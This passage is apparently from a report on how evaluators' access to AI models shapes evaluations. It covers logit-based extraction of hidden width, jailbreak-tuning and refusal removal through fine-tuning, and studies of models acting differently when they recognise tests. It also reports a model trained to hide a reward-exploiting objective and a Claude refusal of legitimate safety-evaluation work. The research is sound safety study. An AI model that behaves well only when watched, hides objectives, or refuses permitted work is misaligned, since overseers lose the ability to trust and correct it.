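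*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows analytically that lower perplexity does not always mean more correct answers. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gave the right answer a probability of 51% every time would get all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. A second model that gave the right answer 99% on nine questions and 30% on the tenth would get one wrong, but its average loss would be only 0.13. Perplexity favours a more confident model as long as its accuracy is high enough for that confidence, so it would select the second model.

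An evaluator cannot calculate any of this from a service that returns only text. Log-probabilities for the model's own replies don't help either, because perplexity requires the probabilities of text the evaluator supplied.

### Does the model know when it is right?

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

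$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|G_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(G_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(G_m)\bigr|$$

If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 70 right, and is 60% confident in another 100 and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 10 percentage points. Michaelov and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of where such information would be crucial.

An outsider with a text-only service can ask the model to state its confidence, but as the same paper notes, a model can't directly look up its own output probabilities, so nothing guarantees that the number it writes matches them. The outsider can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 repetitions, the estimated frequency of an answer that the model gives half the time has a standard error of five percentage points, and the evaluator must pay for 100 replies per question. A service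 that returns the top few log-probabilities gives a much better estimate when the answer is a single letter.

Access matters less for models that reason before answering. The probability of their final answer depends on the reasoning before it, which varies between attempts. Even someone with the weights has to sample many lines of reasoning to estimate the answer's overall probability, so open and closed models need roughly the same procedure.

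### Finding memorised test questions

A model may score well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions. Michaelov and colleagues describe this overlap as a potentially substantial confound, which weights alone do not resolve when the developer keeps the training data secret. Researchers have tried to detect it from probabilities. The simplest test relies on the fact that models tend to have a lower loss on text they have been trained on. The Min-K% test looks only at the set $L$ of the least probable tokens in a text, for instance the lowest 20%:

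$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, while memorised text contains fewer, so a higher Min-K% score suggests memorisation. Min-K%++ refines this score by taking each token's log-probability, subtracting the mean for all possible tokens at that position, and dividing by their standard deviation. This accounts for positions where almost any token would have had a low probability, but it requires the model's full probability distribution at each position.

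These tests are much weaker than they first appeared. Ran, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *LoRA-Leak* that earlier studies used texts from before a model's training cutoff as examples it had seen, and later texts as examples it hadn't. The two sets differed so much that a classifier could separate them without using the model. With a fair split, the tests performed close to chance on pretraining data.

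These scores work better on data from fine-tuning. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on MedQA, a set of medical questions, and tried to tell which texts were in the training set. Their attacks reached an AUC of 0.775, meaning that a text from the training set would score higher than one from outside it about 78% of the time. That is weak evidence about a single question, but averaging over a whole benchmark could give much stronger evidence, provided the evaluator has a comparable set of questions that were certainly not in the model's training data.

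On a text-only service, an evaluator can show the model the first half of a test question and see whether it writes the second half. A long word-for-word match is hard to explain without memorisation. If the model fails to produce one, that shows very little, because the developer may have trained it not to recite its data. Closed models have an advantage because outsiders can run fewer tests that might expose contamination. The advantage is probably smaller than the difference in access suggests, though, because the probability tests perform poorly on pretraining data.

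### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 replies to a certain request. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent replies is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

Setting this to 95% with $p = 0.0001$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956,$$

so an evaluator needs about 30,000 replies to be reasonably sure of seeing the behaviour once. A smaller test of 1,000 replies would miss it about 90% of the time. To measure how often the behaviour occurs, with a standard error of a tenth of its true rate, the evaluator would need about a million replies. All these figures are for one request, and a benchmark may contain hundreds.

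An evaluator who has a model's weights can compute the probability of a specified reply from the logits in a single pass, even if that probability is one in a trillion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that log-probabilities allow more accurate estimates for this reason, and notes that rate limits on a public service can prevent evaluators from collecting enough samples for a statistically significant result.

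The advantage is largest when the dangerous reply has a fixed form, such as a particular command that would delete a database. Most harmful behaviour can take many forms. A model may often give instructions for making a poison even if the probability of any particular version is tiny. That probability is a lower bound on the total, and the evaluator has to combine it with sampling or sum over many versions to get closer.

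A probability calculated from the logits also matches how often a reply appears only if the software running the model picks tokens in exact proportion to their probabilities. Many services use settings that favour the most likely tokens, and some exclude unlikely ones. A reply with a probability of one in 10,000 under the raw model may then be rarer, more common or impossible on the deployed service. Logits are therefore best for describing the model itself, but samples are better for describing the service.

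Unequal access again makes the closed model look safer when the behaviour is rare. An evaluator may report that an open model has a one in 10,000 chance of issuing the dangerous command, and that a closed model never issued it in 1,000 attempts. At 95% confidence, the closed model's result is compatible with any rate up to about one in 330, so the closed model could be about 30 times as likely to issue the command.

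| Measurement | Text only | Top few log-probabilities of each generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice by letter | Replaced by written answers | Usually possible |
| Multiple choice by full answer | Replaced by written answers | Mostly impossible |
| Perplexity, bits per byte | Impossible | Impossible |
| Calibration | Stated confidence or repeated sampling | Possible for one-token answers |
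| Memorised test data | Completion of known text | Completion of known text |
| Probability of a specified string | Sampling | Sampling, with some help for very short strings |

Some services let the user write the start of the model's reply. An evaluator could then go through a text one token at a time and look for the text's next token among the model's few most likely predictions. This takes one call per token and misses the least probable tokens, which Min-K% requires and which contribute most to perplexity.

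### Why companies withhold probabilities

Outsiders could once get more probability data from closed models. EleutherAI's *lm_perplexity*, a program for testing language models on a large collection of text called the Pile, calculated the perplexity of OpenAI's GPT-3 using log-probabilities from the company's API. It also ran GPT-2, whose weights are public, on a local machine. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 that gives users either the full probability distribution or the probabilities of tokens they choose. Some APIs still return log-probabilities for the text the model generates, but the companies don't fully explain their calculations, and the values can vary between runs.

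Probabilities help attackers, as the previous section described, and they can also reveal how a company built its model. Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2024 with an attack based on simple linear algebra. In the last step of a typical language model, a vector $h$ with $d$ entries represents the text so far. The model multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

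$$z = Wh, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{V \times d}$$

A model might have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden width $d$ of 4,096. Each reply comes with a vector of 100,000 logits, and every such vector is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of $W$. An attacker can send 5,000 different prompts and make the resulting logit vectors the columns of a matrix. Its rank, the largest number of linearly independent columns, will be 4,096 instead of 5,000. In practice, rounding adds a little noise, so the attacker looks for where the matrix's singular values drop sharply to almost zero. Log-probabilities work nearly as well as logits, because subtracting one token's value from all the others removes the shared constant.

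Returning only the top few log-probabilities does not necessarily prevent this. If the API also lets users raise the scores of chosen tokens, an attacker can push any token into the top few, record its log-probability, correct for the change, and repeat this for as many tokens as the attack needs. Carlini and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

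The hidden width is commercially sensitive because competitors can use it to get a good estimate of a model's size. The leak does not let anyone copy the model, since the matrix $W$ is only its last layer. *Expanding External Access* nevertheless treats such leaks as a real drawback of giving evaluators log-probabilities, and suggests reducing the risk through controlled access and legal agreements. An evaluator under contract could receive probabilities that the company would not offer to every customer.

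### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In November 2026, perplexity became part of a debate about how to slow AI development when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. The article included OpenAI's own figures, which the company had hesitated to publish because they would show competitors where it stood. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the article the most important thing the company had published in a while.

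The figures cover 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

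Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, adds that GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. It also lists the objections that developers can shift the loss figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement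 learning, which may be more dangerous.

Outside researchers can test the first objection on open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models whose base models, the versions produced by pretraining, were also available. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity, corrected for differences in how the models split text, and estimated that capability rose 6.9 points a year on a capability index when perplexity stayed the same. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a limit made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

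Such figures are much easier to check for open models, as the same study shows. Critics of OpenAI's chart had objected that newer models train more on code, which could exaggerate their progress on a test made of code. Ivanov repeated the measurements on web text and other material, all newer than the models' training data, and found that the choice of material hardly affected the result. Ivanov also published the program. Access was still limited in practice, because one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was too large for the available machine.

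Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this exercise on OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An outsider with the models could check for that correction in an afternoon. He also notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Restoring the kind of API that GPT-3 had wouldn't be enough, because the figures describe base models, while customers use versions with further training, and because the test data is private. Anthropic's curve has the same problem, and oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, not the levels, because each company uses its own code.

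A check would therefore need someone inside the companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all developers, but note that OpenAI's article names nobody to judge whether a company has kept to the limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Its three measurements cover AI's share of research work, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. They don't include pretraining loss, although evaluators with that much access could presumably measure it.

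Auditors would have to do more than run the test, because a company subject to a limit would want its model's perplexity to look high. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would probably notice that, but subtler tricks might involve the training objective or the way the model splits text. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

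## Tests that retrain or alter the model

Evaluators sometimes train a model further, or edit its weights, before they measure how dangerous it is. They may want to remove refusals, which can hide a model's knowledge. Prompting can also fail to reveal knowledge that a model still has. In the experiment described earlier, Che and colleagues used prompts to recover almost none of the biology knowledge that was supposed to have been removed from a model, but recovered nearly all of it by changing the model. Evaluators also have a more practical reason to test open-weight models this way, since anyone who downloads one can make the same changes.

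Evaluators can fine-tune a model only to stop refusing, which should leave its knowledge about the same. They can also fine-tune it on biology or hacking tasks, which may give it new abilities. In that case, the score depends on the evaluators' data and skill as well as on the model. Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly instead of training it on new examples.

### Who can alter a model

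Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses that copy through the API. The company chooses the training method and can reject examples that look harmful.

| | Downloaded weights | Closed model with a fine-tuning API | Closed model without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anything | Whatever passes the provider's moderation | None |
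| Training method | Any | The settings the provider offers | None |
| Direct edits to the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Who can test the worst case | Anyone with enough computing power and skill | Customers, in part | The developer and anyone it lets in |

Computing power and skill limit who can retrain the largest open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect mainly well-resourced attackers to fine-tune frontier models. But one such attacker can then share the altered copy with everyone else.

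Developers of open models rarely report testing them after tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal signals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported such tests. Other developers may have run them without publishing them.

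### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to see whether the model could reach the company's threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance the biological abilities of open models.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They played the part of an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They call this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

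In one stage, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver must find a hidden string.

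The comparison models did not get the same treatment:

| Model | What the researchers altered |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | Removed refusals and trained it for biology or cybersecurity |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (open) | Nothing; they used jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling to get past refusals |
| OpenAI o3 (closed), in biology | Used a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse |
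| OpenAI o3 (closed), in cybersecurity | Nothing; the public version refused only 0.7% of the time |
| OpenAI o4-mini (closed) | Removed refusals, for a side experiment on filtered training data |

The researchers trained only gpt-oss for maximum harmful ability. The other open-weight models also lacked its browsing tools. As a partial substitute, the researchers tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web search.

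Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

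Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. In simulated attacks on computer networks, all the models scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

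Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other open models' worst cases. This bias works against their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk. On three of the four in-house biology tests, at least one unaltered rival came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and fine-tuning the rivals could only have raised their best scores. On the fourth, which covered troubleshooting laboratory work, gpt-oss was significantly ahead even before fine-tuning, and nobody knows how much of that lead would remain if the rivals had received the same training and tools. The study is therefore decent evidence that the release added little to what open models could already do, but it is a poor basis for ranking those models by their worst case.

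The comparison with o3 is also uneven, but the cybersecurity ranking is fairly reliable because the specially trained model did not outperform o3, and the same training is unlikely to have made o3 worse. The study does not measure o3's own worst case, though, because even the helpful-only version of o3 had no extra training in biology.

METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered all six of its most urgent recommendations at least partly addressed. The review was narrow because OpenAI would only consider suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

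METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can use the published scores to compare gpt-oss with other models, but not to check OpenAI's conclusion that the fine-tuned model stayed below High.

### Can tampering predict prompt attacks?

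Tampering would be useful for testing closed models too if it could also show whether they are vulnerable to prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues tested this idea on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, which they had made with eight unlearning methods. They used their prompt attacks as stand-ins for unknown future ones.

The study used two types of adversarial fine-tuning, one changing all the weights and the other training only a small add-on. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of the two recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied prompt attacks that the researchers building the defences could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 versions. The fine-tuning attacks needed little training, at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the biology score by more than 25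 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Adversarial fine-tuning gave a good cautious estimate of how much a prompt attack might recover. Gentler changes were more useful for predicting which versions were weak. The results of pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and of fine-tuning on harmless text both correlated with the success of the institute's attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that used only prompt attacks improved its predictions of the worst prompt attack, but with four predictors the correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.83.

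The 65 versions are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because all came from one small model and nearly all were successive snapshots of the same eight training runs. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine models, most of them trained to resist jailbreaks. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. On the original Llama model, as reported earlier, the best prompt attack did slightly better than the best tampering attack. A tampering test is therefore a useful warning about prompt attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that a prompt attack won't do better.

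If an open model does badly after tampering, that is some reason to expect that it is vulnerable to undiscovered prompt attacks. Outsiders have no such warning for a closed model, and they may wrongly treat the lack of one as evidence of safety. The closed model's developer could run the same test on its own weights and publish the result.

### Fine-tuning closed models through an API

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the most powerful closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that outsiders could fine-tune. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. OpenAI screened customers' training data, as did Amazon, which sold fine-tuning for Claude, but Google's Vertex AI service did not.

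The main experiments used 100 harmful examples hidden among harmless ones that made up 98% of the data. In jailbreak-tuning, each harmful example contains a jailbreak prompt, and the attacker uses the same prompt when questioning the trained model. This training makes the model especially vulnerable to that prompt.

Murphy and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a test of 60 harmful requests. Scores run from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples without a jailbreak gave a score of about 0.35. The strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning, which used prompts that told the model to put helpfulness before caution, reached 0.8 or more across the models. Several strong jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average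 and took between one and a half and four hours, although the researchers needed less than an hour to produce a version of GPT-4.1 that did not refuse.

Three of the four OpenAI models checked kept roughly their original scores on a general knowledge test, while GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. StrongREJECT does not check whether answers are correct, so the study shows that the models became willing to help with crimes, but not how much help they could give.

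Moderation did make some difference. Google had none, so the researchers could compare training data that was 2% harmful with data that was entirely harmful. The entirely harmful data made Gemini 1.5 Flash around 50 percentage points more harmful than the 2% data did, but the difference for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash was only 10 to 20 points. These differences show roughly how much an attacker loses by using a moderated API instead of downloaded weights.

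These results are from July 2025, and the companies may have improved their moderation since then. They also apply only to models that the companies let customers fine-tune. Still, they show that fine-tuning attacks can also work on closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same point with an older experiment, in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on about ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API compromised its safety training and cost less than $0.20.

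### Models that resist tampering

If developers could make safety training hard to remove, tests after fine-tuning would help distinguish safer open models from less safe ones. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this resistance fairly by applying nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and searching 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. Without such a search, a model could look resistant merely because the attacker chose a poor learning rate.

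They also required the altered model to remain useful. Write $m_a$ for model $m$ after attack $a$, $H$ for its StrongREJECT score and $U$ for its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The reported worst case is

$$\max_a H(m_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(m_a) \ge 0.9\,U(m).$$

This condition excludes attacks that badly damage the model's capabilities. Without it, the attack that most raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under full fine-tuning also lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this much may comply with every request but give answers too poor to be of much use to a criminal.

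All 21 models ended up above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of them. In smaller experiments with larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, so size did not seem to protect them.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with defences against such attacks. The most resistant used a method called TAR, which lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) explains that a defence can succeed either by stopping a model from becoming harmful or by making it useless when it does. TAR also damaged the model for ordinary users. Even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

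Hossain and colleagues also found that a defence could work well against a weak attack and fail against a strong one. They tuned a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and it cut Qwen3-8B's score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. None of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. The weak attack is closer to what a customer can do through a moderated API, at least in its share of harmful data, so the defence might help a closed service but do little for a downloaded model.

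Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples or more of adversarial fine-tuning, but other researchers' tests put the limit at several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering dangerous material out of the original training data, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. Such a model can still answer questions about the material, however, if given the relevant textbook.

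An attacker may also avoid fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests defences including TAR against abliteration. It argues that the designers of these defences assumed an attacker would need fine-tuning to add harmful abilities, when the model may already have them. A developer who tests only with fine-tuning could miss this.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a compromise between open and closed release. The developer lets users retrain most of the weights but protects a small safety-critical part, for instance by freezing or encrypting it. The proposal excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but a score under this rule isn't comparable with one from TamperBench, which lets the attacker change anything.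 The partly protected model would look safer simply because its attackers had less freedom.

### Does a closed model need a worst-case figure?

Tse and colleagues argue that open releases should trigger safety measures at lower levels of capability than closed ones. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. They think the thresholds for closed models can be higher because restricted access and built-in safeguards reduce some of the risk. A closed model's developer can also add a safeguard or withdraw the model later, while an open model's developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

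On this view, publishing a fine-tuned score for a closed service would mislead readers, because no customer can obtain that model. The argument is sound if the service doesn't offer fine-tuning. A comparison of the best version of each model that users can obtain should put the open model's fine-tuned score next to the closed model's API score.

Other researchers think this leaves out too much. Che and colleagues include leaked weights and fine-tuning APIs among the reasons for tampering tests. Murphy and colleagues compare releasing any model that customers can fine-tune to releasing its "evil twin", which has the same abilities but no safeguards. They want companies to show that such a model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

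Developers may also already have an unrestricted version of a model, as OpenAI did with o3. Safeguards on the public version don't stop an employee or a thief from misusing the unrestricted one. Wallace and colleagues also used the unrestricted version to estimate the most that an attacker could get from the public model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

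How much the worst case should count depends on how likely it is. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on a closed service and 90% of the time on its unprotected weights, and there is a 5% chance that attackers steal the weights within a year. The expected success rate is then 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 14%. For an open model whose weights are equally vulnerable, the rate is 90% from the day of release. These invented numbers support treating open models more strictly. But a 5% chance that attackers steal a model that could help someone start a pandemic would still be a serious risk, and a developer who never tested the unprotected model wouldn't know about it.

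There is therefore a strong case for testing closed models this way, as long as nobody presents the results as what customers can do now. The tests need not be very expensive, because companies that already have a helpful-only version of their model can start with that. Training a model for a harmful specialty costs more and matters most when the model is close to a dangerous threshold.

| Test | Claim about an open-weight model | Claim about a closed model |
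|---|---|---|
| No alteration | What someone gets by running the released copy | What a customer gets, if the service's filters are on |
| Refusals removed | What an attacker with modest skills could get | What a thief or insider could get, and a high estimate for jailbreaks |
| Training for a harmful specialty | What a well-funded attacker could build | What a well-funded thief could build |
| Fine-tuning through the company's API | Not needed, because attackers can use the weights | What customers can get past moderation |

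Removing refusals also changes what a comparison measures. In TamperBench, nearly all the small models became willing to help, so their harmfulness scores were close together. The scores also reward clear and specific answers. Llama 3 models trained to follow instructions often scored higher after an attack than versions without that training, because they gave better answers rather than refusing less. Zingg and colleagues doubt that hardening an open model improves security much while attackers can easily remove its safeguards. Once the refusals are gone, the important difference between two models is probably how capable they are, and StrongREJECT is a poor test of that. A worst-case comparison needs tests of real ability in biology or hacking, with the same tools and similar training for every model.

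## Looking inside the model and at its reasoning

The tests described so far judge a model by its output, even when evaluators have retrained it first. Anyone with the weights can also record the model's activations while it generates an answer. Two models may give the same harmless answer for different reasons. Casper and colleagues argue that an audit gives more assurance if it finds a good reason for the right behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

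### Probes, features and steering

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations, such as whether the model is treating a prompt as a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a probe based on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Write $a(x)$ for the activations at one layer after the model has read the last token of prompt $x$. The probe is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, scaled to length one:

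$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\bigr), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A new prompt's score is $a(x)\cdot\hat v$, and a low score means its activations resemble those for test prompts. If activations had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) for user prompts and (1, 1) for test prompts, $\hat v$ would be (1, 0), and the score would be the first entry.

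Feature analysis is more open-ended than probing, which requires the evaluator to decide in advance what to look for. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations into many features, and researchers work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it most. Anthropic used features to investigate an odd refusal by its closed model Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked for code to make safety tests harder for a model to recognise. The aim was to improve safety evaluations, but Claude objected that the code would undermine them. The researchers wondered whether this objection was a cover story. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while Claude was still reading the prompt, but no new features for concealment or false excuses became active when it gave its reason. Claude had apparently misjudged the request and was sincere about why it refused.

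Steering changes the activations and then observes the effect on behaviour. The evaluator adds a multiple of the probe's direction while the model is running:

$$a \;\to\; a + \alpha\, m\, \hat v$$

Here $m$ is the typical size of the activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Steering can show that a direction influences what the model does, whereas a probe can only show that the direction is correlated with something. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, steering made open-weight models write more about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Too much steering breaks a model, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty answers.

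### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use, which may lead it to behave differently in each. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) presents evaluation awareness as the main reason to give outside evaluators more access. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, testing its outputs won't reveal the problem. Apollo tests AI companies' models for deception before release, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

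The paper's clearest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's closed model o3. When researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't edit o3's reasoning this way, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its reasoning.

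Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

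A model's activations might reveal evaluation awareness that it doesn't state. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of turns and spoken awareness in 0.8%. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that analysis, adds that another 0.3% showed both. The model therefore stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the internal methods detected it in only about a quarter of those. If these methods miss most of the awareness that the model states openly, the 6.5% figure is a rough estimate at best.

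Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. Their probe could separate ordinary chat from test prompts in all six, but its scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The models may have recognized the tests without saying so, or the probe may have reacted to the style of test questions, which differs from that of ordinary chat.

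Donnelly and colleagues tried to settle such questions by building a model whose awareness they could observe. They trained the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, but no method did so reliably. The methods were ten probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from a general knowledge test but on only 2.6% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, so the experiment mostly covers awareness of exam questions. Awareness during a safety test might be easier or harder to detect.

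Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning access, model versions with fewer safeguards, and whatever steering tools the developer uses in its own tests. The o3 experiment is a good argument for letting evaluators edit reasoning. The argument for giving them activations is weaker at present, because the methods for interpreting activations are unreliable. But without access to Mythos Preview's activations, nobody outside Anthropic can check the 6.5% figure.

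### What auditors find with different access

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team looks for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That count alone doesn't show how much the teams' access helped them. The game also didn't test whether the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none.

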